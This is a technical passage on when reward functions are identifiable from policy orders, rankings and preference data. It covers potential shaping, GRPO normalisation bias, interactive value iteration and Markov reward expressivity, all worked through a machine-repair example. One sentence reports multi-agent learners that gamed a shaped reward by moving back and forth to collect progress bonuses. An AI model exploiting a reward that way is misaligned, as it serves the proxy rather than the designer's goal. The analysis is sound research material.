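There is a similar theorem for a fixed horizon if rewards may depend on the step, and its proof is more direct. Assume that every state can occur at every step under some policy. (If a state can't occur at some step, its reward there has no effect on the start-average order.) Then $r$ and $r'$ give the same start-average order over all policies exactly when, for some $\lambda > 0$ and some potentials with $\Phi_{T+1} = 0$,

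$$r'_t(s,a) = \lambda\, r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

We have already shown that such rewards give the same order. For the converse, let $J$ and $J'$ be the average values under $r$ and $r'$. If all policies tie under $J$, they also tie under $J'$, and any $\lambda > 0$ will do. Otherwise, as in the argument about two transition models, each policy ties with some coin-toss mixture of a best and a worst policy, and the mixture is the same under both rewards. The value of a mixture is linear in the bias of the coin, so there are constants $\lambda > 0$ and $b$ such that $J'(\pi) = \lambda J(\pi) + b$ for every policy $\pi$.

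Now consider the difference $h_t(s,a) = r'_t(s,a) - \lambda r_t(s,a)$ as a reward function in its own right. Every policy earns the same total $b$ from it, so every policy is optimal for it. Let $\psi_t(s)$ be its optimal values. By the performance-difference identity, a policy falls short of the optimum by its expected sum of losses $\psi_t(s) - h_t(s,a) - \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\psi_{t+1}(s')$. No policy falls short, and for any state, action and step, some policy reaches that state and takes that action with positive probability. So every loss is zero, which means that

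$$h_t(s,a) = \psi_t(s) - \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\psi_{t+1}(s').$$

Setting $\Phi_t = -\psi_t$ gives the formula. The key step is that a step-dependent reward function gives every action zero advantage under every policy exactly when it has this form. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves this much more generally, including for infinite sets of states and actions.

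If the machine can start in either state, a step-dependent reward function for two days has six numbers, one for each action on each day. The potentials account for four of them and the scale for another, which leaves one number to determine the order. Every step-dependent reward function for two days gives the same order as some stationary reward function in which repair has zero reward, but this is not true for three days.

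Whether redistribution is safe depends on the environment, as in the earlier example of the averaged reward for hard use, but potential shaping is safe whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the bonus is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for the transition that actually occurs. Bahrpeyma stresses this point in discussing the 1999 theorem. By the theorem's converse, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal when nothing is known about the dynamics. When the dynamics are known, many other bonuses also keep them optimal.

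Keeping only the optimal policies is a much weaker requirement than keeping the order. GH is the machine's only optimal policy for every $m$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, but the other three policies are ranked in three different orders within that range. Skalse and Abate describe all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies in discounted problems. Each change comes from choosing any new value function, giving the optimal actions exactly the rewards it requires, and giving every other action less than it would need to be optimal.

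*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies exploration bonuses, which reward a program for visiting unfamiliar states. One earlier correction was to subtract all of an episode's bonuses on its last step. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are long and rewards very rare, this and similar methods did no better than the uncorrected bonus. The paper's new method adjusts a bonus only when it would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. It outperformed the uncorrected bonus, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining policies keep their order. It also relies on the program's own value estimates to tell which actions are best, so in practice the guarantee for optimal policies is only as good as those estimates.

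### When the reward must be the same at every step

The potentials in the fixed-horizon theorem generally make the reward depend on the step, but the machine's rewards do not depend on the step. Suppose two stationary reward functions $r$ and $r'$ give the same start-average order for the two-day machine, starting in W. As before, every policy earns the same total from the difference $h = r' - \lambda r$, and $h$ is also stationary because $r$ and $r'$ are.

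On day two only one reward remains. If $h$ differed between gentle and hard use, two policies that differ only on day two would have different totals of $h$. So $h$ depends only on the state, with values $h(W)$ and $h(B)$. On day one, gentle use gives a total of $h(W) + h(W)$, while hard use gives $h(W) + \tfrac12 h(W) + \tfrac12 h(B)$. These are equal only if $h(W) = h(B)$. So $h$ is a constant $c$, and $r' = \lambda r + c$.

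So the order over all policies determines the machine's reward function up to scale and a constant, and with repair fixed at 0 and hard use at 1, it determines $m$ exactly. This explains why the shaping example went wrong. Averaged over next states, its rewards were 0.4 for gentle use, 1.5 for hard use and $-1$ for repair. Adding 1 and dividing by 2.5 turns them into the original machine with $m = 0.56$, for which GH is indeed best. More generally, a potential of $\varphi > 0$ in B turns $m$ into

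$$\frac{m + \varphi}{1 + \tfrac32\varphi},$$

which differs from $m$ unless $m = 2/3$. At that value gentle and hard use earn the same in the long run, and the shaping amounts to a change of scale and a constant.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a single observed policy instead of an order over all policies. Their agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, known as entropy regularisation. Such an agent takes every action with positive probability, so we can infer from the ratios of these probabilities how much better one action is than another. Without the bonus, an optimal policy usually takes one action per state, and we would learn from it only that the reward lies in that policy's cone.

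If rewards may depend on the step, Cao and colleagues find that one number for each state and step remains free, as with the potentials above. For a stationary reward, they give two conditions that together determine it up to a constant. The scale is also fixed, because the weight of the bonus for randomising is known. Full access requires that every state can occur at the last decision. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected number of steps spent in each state, and full action rank requires as many linearly independent lists as there are states.

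The machine meets both conditions when it starts in W. It can be working or broken on day two, and gentle use on day one gives 2 working days and 0 broken ones, while hard use gives 1.5 and 0.5 on average. If the machine always starts in B, it spends one day in each state whatever the operator does, so the reward for repair can be any number without affecting the order.

The same two conditions are enough when we know the order instead of a regularised policy. Full access makes $h$ depend only on the state, as in the argument for day two. If $n(s)$ is the expected number of steps in state $s$, then $\sum_s n(s)h(s) = b$ for every sequence of actions. The constant $h(s) = b/T$ satisfies all these equations because the $n(s)$ always add up to $T$, and full action rank rules out any other solution.

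A process that alternates between two groups of states regardless of the actions fails the first condition. Over an even number of steps, adding 1 to every reward in one group and subtracting 1 from every reward in the other leaves every total reward unchanged, even though the reward is stationary and the change is not a constant.

### Separate scales for separate states

In a one-step problem, the reward can be scaled and shifted differently in each state without changing dominance, because dominance only compares values within the same state. Replacing $r(s,a)$ with $\lambda(s)\,r(s,a) + c(s)$, where every $\lambda(s)$ is positive, keeps the order of the actions in each state, including random choices between them.

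The start-average order does depend on the scales. Suppose an operator works for one day on either a sturdy machine or a fragile one, with equal probability:

| | Sturdy machine | Fragile machine | Average | Average with fragile rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hard use | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always gentle use | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

Doubling the rewards for the fragile machine reverses the order of the two policies' averages, although the policies remain incomparable by dominance. The best policy overall is still to use the sturdy machine hard and the fragile one gently. An operator who can tell the machines apart can therefore keep the same policy, but one who has to treat both alike will now choose differently. Adding separate constants $c(s)$ leaves both orders unchanged, because they add the same amount to every policy's average.

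With more than one step, adding a separate constant to the reward in each state can change which policy dominates. The operator has no choice to make in B, but the reward for repair still matters because earlier choices affect how often the operator ends up there. At $m = 0.6$, GH strictly dominates HH because its value in W on day one is 1.6, compared with 1.5 for HH, and the two policies tie everywhere else. Adding 0.4 to the reward for each day of repair raises HH's value in W on day one to $1.5 + \tfrac12(0.4) = 1.7$ and leaves GH's at 1.6. The policies still tie everywhere else, so HH now strictly dominates GH.

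Separate scales leave dominance unchanged only where no such trade-off arises. For example, if an operator is responsible for one of two workshops and no action in one can lead to the other, each workshop can have its own scale over any horizon.

### Per-prompt normalisation in language-model training

Rescaling state by state is common in training language models. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them, often with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive rescaled score more likely and the others less likely. Treating the prompt as a state and the whole answer as a single action makes this a one-step problem.

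Subtracting a fixed number from the rewards for each prompt would not change how policies rank. Dividing them by a fixed positive number for each prompt would preserve dominance but could change the average order. The average order matters here because the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so improving the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another. However, the divisor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes during training. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $p$ changes as the model learns. The weight of a correct answer therefore changes as well, an effect that no fixed change to the reward function has.

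Liu and colleagues pointed out the resulting bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a group of eight answers split 7 to 1 has a smaller standard deviation than one split evenly, so the division inflates its scores. Prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails so get more weight than those it solves about half the time. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and corrects a separate bias in how the training loss treats long answers.

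*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what the division optimises. Without it, and in the limit of large groups, training increases the sum of the success rates $p$ over prompts. With it, training increases the sum of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small improvement on a prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time has a weight of about 4.6, compared with 2 for a prompt at 50%. The function increases with $p$, so a policy that does better on every prompt still ranks higher. When each policy does better on some prompts, the arcsine total can rank them differently from the average success rate. For example, a model that solves each of two prompts 60% of the time has a higher average success rate than one that always solves the first and solves the second 15% of the time (0.6 against 0.575), but a lower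 arcsine total (3.54 against 3.94). The expected value of any fixed reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, and the arcsine total isn't, so the new order is not the start-average order of any reward function.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on school mathematics problems, using a model with about a billion parameters. Dropping the division and changing the length correction gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs. Training also stopped after 80 steps, when all the variants were still changing, so the experiment can't show whether they would eventually give different results.

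*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines where training ends up for a less common kind of reward, which depends on the other answers in the group. With a bonus for diverse answers, the calculations predict that the division shifts the balance between two answers by as much as 0.19. Trained models with nine billion parameters settled within 0.01 of the predictions.

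Even without the division, training doesn't follow the original rewards exactly. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, subtracting the average leaves nothing to learn from, so only mixed groups affect training. Every mixed group contains at least one success, so on a hard prompt its average tends to be higher than the model's true success rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that training therefore gives correct answers too little credit on hard prompts and too much on sufficiently easy ones, with or without the division.

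## Why ranking rewards or episodes is not enough

Weng studies decision problems in which we know the transition probabilities but only the order of the rewards. For example, an operator might know the order of the machine's three rewards but not the value of $m$. This order is enough to compare some policies, but often not enough to identify the best one.

Weng shows this with an example equivalent to running the machine forever, with each day's reward counting half as much as the previous day's. Suppose the reward is 2 for hard use, 1 for gentle use and 0 for repair. Starting from a working machine, constant hard use is then worth 3.2 and constant gentle use is worth 2. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0 instead, constant hard use is worth 16 and constant gentle use is worth 18. The order of the three rewards is the same in both cases, but the better policy is different. On the scale from 0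 to 1, the two sets of rewards correspond to $m = 0.5$ and $m = 0.9$, and the two policies tie at $m = 0.8$.

We can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, so with only two reward levels, their order determines how policies rank. For example, in a game of fixed length where each step either scores or doesn't, any two numbers rank the policies identically as long as scoring gets the higher one. With three levels, we must also choose the middle reward, and with $n$ levels we must choose $n - 2$ rewards.

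### What a ranking of rewards settles

Let the reward levels be $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$. For a policy $\pi$ followed from a given state at a given step, let $C_k(\pi)$ be the expected number of rewards at level $k$ or above. A reward at level 3 is the lowest reward plus the gap from level 1 to level 2 plus the gap from level 2 to level 3, and the same holds for every other level. Adding up all the rewards in this way gives

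$$v(\pi) = x_1 C_1(\pi) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} (x_k - x_{k-1})\, C_k(\pi).$$

Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, proves the discounted version of this formula. $C_1(\pi)$ is just the number of steps left, which is the same for every policy, so the first term cancels when we compare two policies:

$$v(\pi) - v(\sigma) = \sum_{k=2}^{n} (x_k - x_{k-1})\,\big(C_k(\pi) - C_k(\sigma)\big).$$

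If $C_k(\pi) \ge C_k(\sigma)$ at every level, $\pi$ is worth at least as much as $\sigma$ whatever the reward values are, because the gaps between levels are positive. If $\pi$ has the lower count at any level, we can make $\sigma$ worth more by making the gap below that level large and all the other gaps tiny. So we can conclude from the ranking alone that $\pi$ is worth at least as much as $\sigma$ exactly when, for every level, $\pi$ has at least as many expected rewards at or above that level as $\sigma$ does. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

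For a machine that is working on day one, the expected counts are:

| Policy | Rewards of 0 | Rewards of $m$ | Rewards of 1 | $m$ or above | 1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GH | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HG | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| HH | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The last two columns show that GH beats GG and HG, and that HH beats HG, for every $m$ strictly between 0 and 1. The other three pairs, which tie at $m = 1/2$, 2/3 and 3/4, are not ranked. GH has more rewards of at least $m$ than HH but fewer rewards of 1, and GG has the same kind of trade-off with both HG and HH. The ranking rules out GG and HG as best policies but doesn't determine which of GH and HH is better.

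Weng points out that in larger problems the relation usually leaves too many candidates to be useful. One could refine it by comparing the number of top rewards first and using the next level only to break ties. For the machine, this gives the order HH, GH, HG, GG, the same as for any $m$ below 1/2. But under this rule a single top reward outweighs a hundred rewards of the second level, which few operators would accept.

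Another option is to limit the loss from not knowing $m$. GH can be worth up to 1/2 less than HH, when $m$ is close to 0, and HH can be worth up to 1/2 less than GH, when $m$ is close to 1. An operator who tosses a fair coin on day one and then uses a working machine hard on day two is never more than 1/4 below the best policy. This policy is optimal only at $m = 1/2$, but its worst-case loss is the smallest that any policy achieves, which is called the minimax regret. Weng's 2017 paper proves that one can find such a policy from the counts alone, by minimizing the largest shortfall from the highest achievable count. The coin-tossing policy has counts of 7/4 and 5/4, compared with maxima of 2 and 3/2, so it falls short by 1/4 at both levels.

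### Ranking whole episodes

Whole episodes are often easier to compare than single rewards, and a ranking of episodes contains some information about trade-offs. A two-day episode that starts with a working machine has one of four totals: 2 for two days of hard use, $2m$ for two days of gentle use, $1 + m$ for one day of each, and 1 if the machine breaks on day one. Only the comparison between $2m$ and 1 depends on $m$, so a complete ranking of these episodes shows only whether $m$ is above, below or equal to 1/2.

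The episode totals rank as $2 > 1 + m > 2m > 1$ at both $m = 0.6$ and $m = 0.8$. (Episodes that start with a broken machine have totals of 1 and $m$, and 1 is larger in both cases.) But the policies rank differently. At $m = 0.6$, HG is worth 1.3 and GG 1.2, while at $m = 0.8$, HG is worth 1.4 and GG 1.6. HG gives an even chance of $1 + m$ and 1, and GG gives $2m$ for certain. The ranking of totals places $2m$ between $1 + m$ and 1, but which policy is worth more depends on whether $2m$ is above or below their average.

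For this machine, GH is the best policy whenever $m$ exceeds 1/2, so the episode ranking happens to be enough to find it. This depends on the breakage probability. If hard use breaks the machine with probability 0.3, HH has value 1.7 and GH still has value $1 + m$. HH is then best at $m = 0.6$ and GH at $m = 0.8$, although every episode has the same rank in both cases.

Comparing longer episodes narrows $m$ down further. Over three days, the operator can also compare three gentle days, worth $3m$, with two hard days and a repair, worth 2, which shows whether $m$ is above 2/3. But any fixed horizon has only finitely many episodes to compare, so the ranking usually only narrows $m$ to an interval.

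*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a learner over many steps without giving it a reward. The learner runs groups of episodes from the same initial state and receives only labels showing which of two episodes did better from a given time on. If these labels had no errors, a learner on the machine with breakage probability 0.3 would receive the same ones at $m = 0.6$ as at $m = 0.8$, so no way of processing them could find the best policy in both cases.

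These examples would not work without chance. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible next state, a deterministic policy produces a single episode from any given start, so ranking the episodes also ranks the deterministic policies. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) proves that two reward functions with the same ranking of trajectories have the same optimal policies if the transitions are deterministic. The best value after any action is the highest total reward among the trajectories that start with that action, and the ranking is enough to identify which trajectory has the highest total.

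Memarian and colleagues use this result to speed up learning when rewards are rare. Their program ranks its own past trajectories by the original reward and trains a new reward function that gives frequent feedback and reproduces the ranking. The program learned several simulated locomotion tasks faster than a standard algorithm using the original reward, and sometimes about as fast as one using a hand-designed reward.

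The ranking of episodes doesn't fix the order of all policies even when the environment is deterministic, because a policy can choose its actions at random. Suppose hard use always breaks the machine. From a working machine, GG is worth $2m$. A policy that tosses a fair coin on day one and uses a working machine hard on day two is worth $1 + m/2$. The coin-tossing policy is better at $m = 0.6$ and GG is better at $m = 0.8$, although the episodes rank in the same order at both values.

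With several decision makers, the randomness may come from another agent's choices. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, extend the theorem to groups of learning agents. They fix every agent's policy except one, so that the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem, and conclude that reward functions that rank trajectories the same way give that agent the same best responses. If this holds for every agent, the Nash equilibria are also the same, because each agent's policy in a Nash equilibrium is a best response to the others' policies.

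Abboud and Gal state that the transitions must be deterministic. Their proof also treats the other agents' actions as deterministic, although their setup allows randomised policies. Suppose a colleague oils the machine each day, hard use breaks it only if the colleague forgets, and the colleague forgets with probability 0.3. The next state is then a deterministic function of both people's actions, but for the operator, hard use still breaks the machine with probability 0.3. The operator's best response is HH at $m = 0.6$ and GH at $m = 0.8$, even though the ranking of episodes is the same at both values. The theorem therefore also requires the other agents to act deterministically, and many games have Nash equilibria only in randomised policies.

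Their experiments do suggest that learning a reward from rankings can help in practice. Groups of agents had to find their way through a grid to a series of goals, and they received the reward for progress only every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms tested, agents trained with the method collected a total reward of about 2,156, compared with 1,213 without shaping and 1,307 with a hand-designed potential. But at the original exploration setting, the method's agents reached almost no goals because they had learned to move back and forth, collecting the small reward for progress repeatedly. More exploration reduced the problem.

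### Asking only the questions that matter

If a ranking leaves the choice of policy open, one can ask someone for more information. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, designed an algorithm that puts questions to a human tutor only when it can't otherwise continue. The tutor never has to name a reward value, only to say which of two collections of rewards is better. The algorithm is for discounted problems without a fixed end, but it adapts easily to a fixed horizon:

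1. Start just past the horizon, where the expected count of every reward level is zero.
2. Move back one step. For each state and action, compute the expected count of each level if the decision maker takes that action and then follows the choices already made for later steps.
3. Compare the actions in each state by their counts at or above every level.
4. If this doesn't settle a comparison, check whether one action is better under every reward function that fits the ranking and the tutor's earlier answers.
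5. If the comparison is still open, ask the tutor which of the two collections is better, and store the answer.
6. Record the best action and its counts, and return to step 2 until step 1 of the decision problem is done.

The check in step 4 is a linear program. For two actions with expected counts $N_k$ and $N'_k$, the algorithm minimises $\sum_k (N_k - N'_k)\,x_k$ over all the reward values $x_k$ that are still possible. If the minimum is at least zero, the action with counts $N_k$ is at least as good for all of those values. Each answer from the tutor adds a linear constraint on the values, so a single answer can settle many later comparisons.

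For the two-day machine, the tutor needs to answer only one question. On day two, hard use already ranks higher. On day one, gentle use leads to one reward of $m$ and one of 1, while hard use leads on average to half a reward of 0 and one and a half rewards of 1. Removing one reward of 1 from each side leaves one reward of $m$ against half a reward of 0 and half a reward of 1, so the tutor has to say whether $m$ is better than an even chance of 0 and 1. The tutor could also be asked, without mentioning probabilities, whether two days of gentle use are worth more than one day of hard use and one of repair.

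GH is optimal if the answer is yes, and HH is optimal if it is no. A "no" also settles the order of all four deterministic policies starting from a working machine, because only one order is possible for $m$ below 1/2. A "yes" leaves the order of GG, HG and HH open, but the algorithm doesn't need that order.

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can still be large. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes three ways to reduce it. The first is to wait until the counts for all the actions are known before asking, since a third action may beat both actions the algorithm would have asked about. The second is to ask the most informative question first, such as the one that comes closest to halving the set of possible reward functions. The third is to tolerate small errors in early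 rounds, treating one action as better than another if it could be only slightly worse, and to shrink this tolerance over time.

The paper tested these changes on two practical problems. In one, a controller assigns server capacity to changing demand. In the other, a system prompts a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands, and has to weigh the person's progress against the intrusiveness of the prompts. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, and each row adds one change to the row above.

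| Version | Server capacity | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Waiting for all actions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Most informative question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Tolerating small early errors | 66.3 | 71.2 |

On random problems with 300 states and ten reward levels, the three changes together reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The number of questions depended much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states, which makes sense because the unknowns are the values of the levels.

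The last improvement doesn't apply to a fixed horizon. In an infinite-horizon problem, later rounds recompute every value and so correct early mistakes, but backward induction never returns to a step, so a wrong choice stays in the policy. The third row of the table is therefore the better guide for finite-horizon problems. The answers in these tests also came from randomly generated reward values, whereas a human tutor would make mistakes and might struggle to compare two collections containing fractions of ten different rewards.

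### Turning ranks into numbers with a reference point

Weng's other proposal is to measure every policy against a fixed standard, called a reference point. It specifies what share of rewards falls at each level, and the value of a level is the probability that a random draw from the reference is no better than that level:

$$u(x_k) = \sum_{j \le k} f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the reference's share of rewards at level $j$. These values serve as ordinary numeric rewards, so backward induction works as usual. The resulting optimal policy maximises the chance that a randomly chosen reward from its episode is at least as good as a random draw from the reference.

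For the machine, let the reference have a share $p$ of middle rewards and a share $q$ of top rewards. Rescaling the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 gives

$$m = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

If all three levels are equally common in the reference, $m$ is 1/2. In general, evenly spaced rewards correspond to a reference in which every level is equally likely. Weng sees this as a new way to understand numeric rewards, since someone who assigns 0, 1 and 2 to three outcomes for lack of better numbers has implicitly chosen that reference.

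The reference can be a single level, a distribution, an acceptable past episode or a policy in use. Weng suggests using the recorded play of a good human player as the reference for a computer-controlled player in a strategy game. A reference like this is easier to justify than arbitrary numbers, but the choice of reference still determines the result. With GG from a working machine as the reference, $m$ is 1 and the best policies use the machine gently on day one. With HH as the reference, $m$ is 0 and HH is best. With GH as the reference, $m$ is 1/2 and GH ties with HH for best. Three of the four policies are therefore among the best when measured against themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about using current practice as the reference. Weng concedes that the method moves the difficulty from choosing reward values to choosing a reference.

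Comparing policies directly with each other would avoid this choice, but the results can be circular. Weng gives an example with five reward levels, numbered here from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

- Collection A has 51 rewards at level 4 and 49 at level 1.
- Collection B has 100 rewards at level 3.
- Collection C has 49 rewards at level 5 and 51 at level 2.

A random draw from A beats one from B 51% of the time, and a draw from B beats one from C 51% of the time. But a draw from C beats one from A about 74% of the time, so each collection loses to another. Comparing every collection with the same fixed reference rules out such cycles because each collection then gets a single number.

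### Information about magnitudes in noisy comparisons

When people compare episodes, they make mistakes, and they tend to make more of them when the episodes are close in value. The pattern of mistakes therefore contains information about magnitudes. A common model, often called Bradley–Terry, assumes that a person judges an episode with total reward $R_1$ to be better than one with total reward $R_2$ with probability

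$$\frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The logarithm of the odds is $\beta(R_1 - R_2)$, so choice frequencies reveal differences in total reward.

Two gentle days are worth $2m$, and a breakdown on day one is worth 1. At $\beta = 5$, people choose the gentle days over the breakdown about 73% of the time if $m = 0.6$ and about 95% of the time if $m = 0.8$. In both cases, error-free comparisons would favour the gentle days every time. We don't need to know $\beta$ in advance, because we can estimate it from another comparison, such as two hard days (worth 2) against the breakdown (worth 1).

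*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how much such data reveal in discounted problems. Unlimited comparisons that follow this model with a known $\beta$ determine the reward of every possible transition if they cover episode fragments of every length. If they cover only complete episodes, they determine the reward up to potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, apart from transitions that never occur. Error-free comparisons reveal only an ordering, which Skalse and colleagues find is not enough to compute an optimal policy in stochastic environments.

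The result depends heavily on the form of the errors. If a person picks the worse episode one time in ten, however close the two are, their choices reveal only the order. Unlimited data must also include many judgements of the same pair, because a single choice doesn't show a frequency. An alternative that works even if the person makes no errors is to ask for choices between lotteries over episodes, as in the question about $m$ and an even chance of 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of such preferences determines the reward up to positive scaling and the same kind of shaping.

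### The case for asking how much better

Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this is the wrong kind of data. They prove that no training method using only such judgements can always find the most preferred of the models it can produce.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers can agree on which answer is better for each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree on which prompt matters more. Any method that uses only their judgements of the answers chooses the same model for both developers, so it is wrong for one of them. The operator who has to treat a sturdy and a fragile machine alike faces the same problem.

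This impossibility arises because the choice of models is limited, not because of chance. If training could produce a model with any combination of answers, that model could give the better answer to each prompt, and the judgements would be enough. When there are several steps and chance is involved, a ranking can be insufficient even if every policy is available, as in the machine example.

The theorem also assumes error-free judgements, so it doesn't rule out inferring how strongly people prefer one option from how often they err. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always prefer a corrected answer, whether the original had an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. The choice frequencies would be nearly equal, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement of each pair, which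 can't show how often people would choose each option.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Training then fits the difference between the two answers' rewards to this amount. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, taking an estimated 6–10% longer for each than for a plain choice. No money changed hands, so the amounts are only what people said they would pay.

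In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum mixed two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the payment data put more weight on the preferred model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for training on plain choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on the payment data favored the preferred model in 91.67% of these. Plain choices were therefore usually enough, but the strength of preference was very informative when the methods disagreed.

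The advantage was less uniform when they trained a full language model with seven billion parameters. On held-out answers, the models trained with and without payment data picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by the stated payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on plain choices did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, the model trained on payment data won 5.9% of comparisons and the other won 3.8%. Magnitudes thus mainly changed which improvements the training favoured, as one would expect if plain choices leave out the trade-offs between prompts.

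## Preference orders that no reward function produces

An operator who likes variety might want the two days to differ, and so rank GH (gentle use, then hard use) above GG, and HG above HH. No reward function produces that order for the two-day machine, even if the rewards can differ between the days.

To prove this, let $g_t$, $h_t$ and $b_t$ be the rewards for gentle use, hard use and repair on day $t$. They can be any numbers. Starting from W,

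$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{GH} - \text{GG} &= (g_1 + h_2) - (g_1 + g_2) = h_2 - g_2, \\
\text{HH} - \text{HG} &= \big(h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 + \tfrac12 b_2\big) - \big(h_1 + \tfrac12 g_2 + \tfrac12 b_2\big) = \tfrac12 (h_2 - g_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first difference is always twice the second, so the two have the same sign. The operator needs the first to be positive and the second negative.

The same calculation shows that only ten of the 24 strict orders of the four policies are possible. GH and GG must be in the same order as HH and HG, which leaves 12. The gap between GH and GG is twice as wide as the gap between HH and HG, so GH and GG can't both lie between HH and HG. This rules out HH, GH, GG, HG and its reverse. The other ten all occur, since changing $h_1$ moves HG and HH up or down together.

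Rewards can't express the operator's preference because a working machine on day two is in the same state whatever happened on day one. If the state also records the first day's action, the rewards can be 1 for hard use after gentle use, 2 for gentle use after hard use, and 0 otherwise. GH and HG are then both worth 1 (HG receives the 2 only half the time), while GG and HH are worth 0. With this record, rewards can produce all 24 orders. But the problem is larger, with eight deterministic Markov policies instead of four for a machine that starts in W. If the state records every past action, the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

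### Tasks with and without a reward function

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested a version of it. They allowed only Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. A designer, Alice, first decides what she wants and then writes a reward function for a learner, Bob. She can describe what she wants in one of three ways:

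- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial order over policies
- a partial order over trajectories of a fixed length.

Abel and colleagues study discounted problems with one starting state and deterministic stationary policies. For each kind of task, they find examples that no Markov reward expresses.

In one example, Alice accepts only one of two policies that differ solely in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies have the same value at the start under any reward function, so no reward function can express her preference if policies are compared only there. Dominance also compares values in unreached states, where a reward function can give the two policies different values.

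Their other example resembles the machine operator's wish for variety. With two states and two actions, Alice accepts only the two policies that use a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two unwanted policies are optimal as well. A more natural task of this kind is "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid whose state is its position. No Markov reward ranks the four constant-direction policies above all the others.

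Abel and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "acceptable". In the first, all acceptable policies must be exactly optimal. In the second, which is easier to satisfy, they need only be better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the machine's operator accepts every policy except HG. At $m = 0.8$, HG ranks last, so the acceptable policies meet the second condition. But no reward makes only those three policies optimal, because if GH and GG tie, then HH and HG also tie, which makes HG optimal too.

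A linear program finds a suitable reward when one exists. For fixed visit counts, a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so each required comparison is a linear inequality. The program maximizes the margin $\varepsilon$ by which the rewards satisfy all of these inequalities. For the operator who likes variety, the inequalities are $\text{GH} - \text{GG} \ge \varepsilon$ and $\text{HG} - \text{HH} \ge \varepsilon$. Adding the first to twice the second gives $0 \ge 3\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive and the program finds no suitable reward. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only needs comparisons with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, because a policy that no single change improves is optimal.

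This method takes polynomial time if rewards can be any real numbers. If Alice has to pick them from a finite list, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard. The method also works for several environments at once. But even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in both, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will work in.

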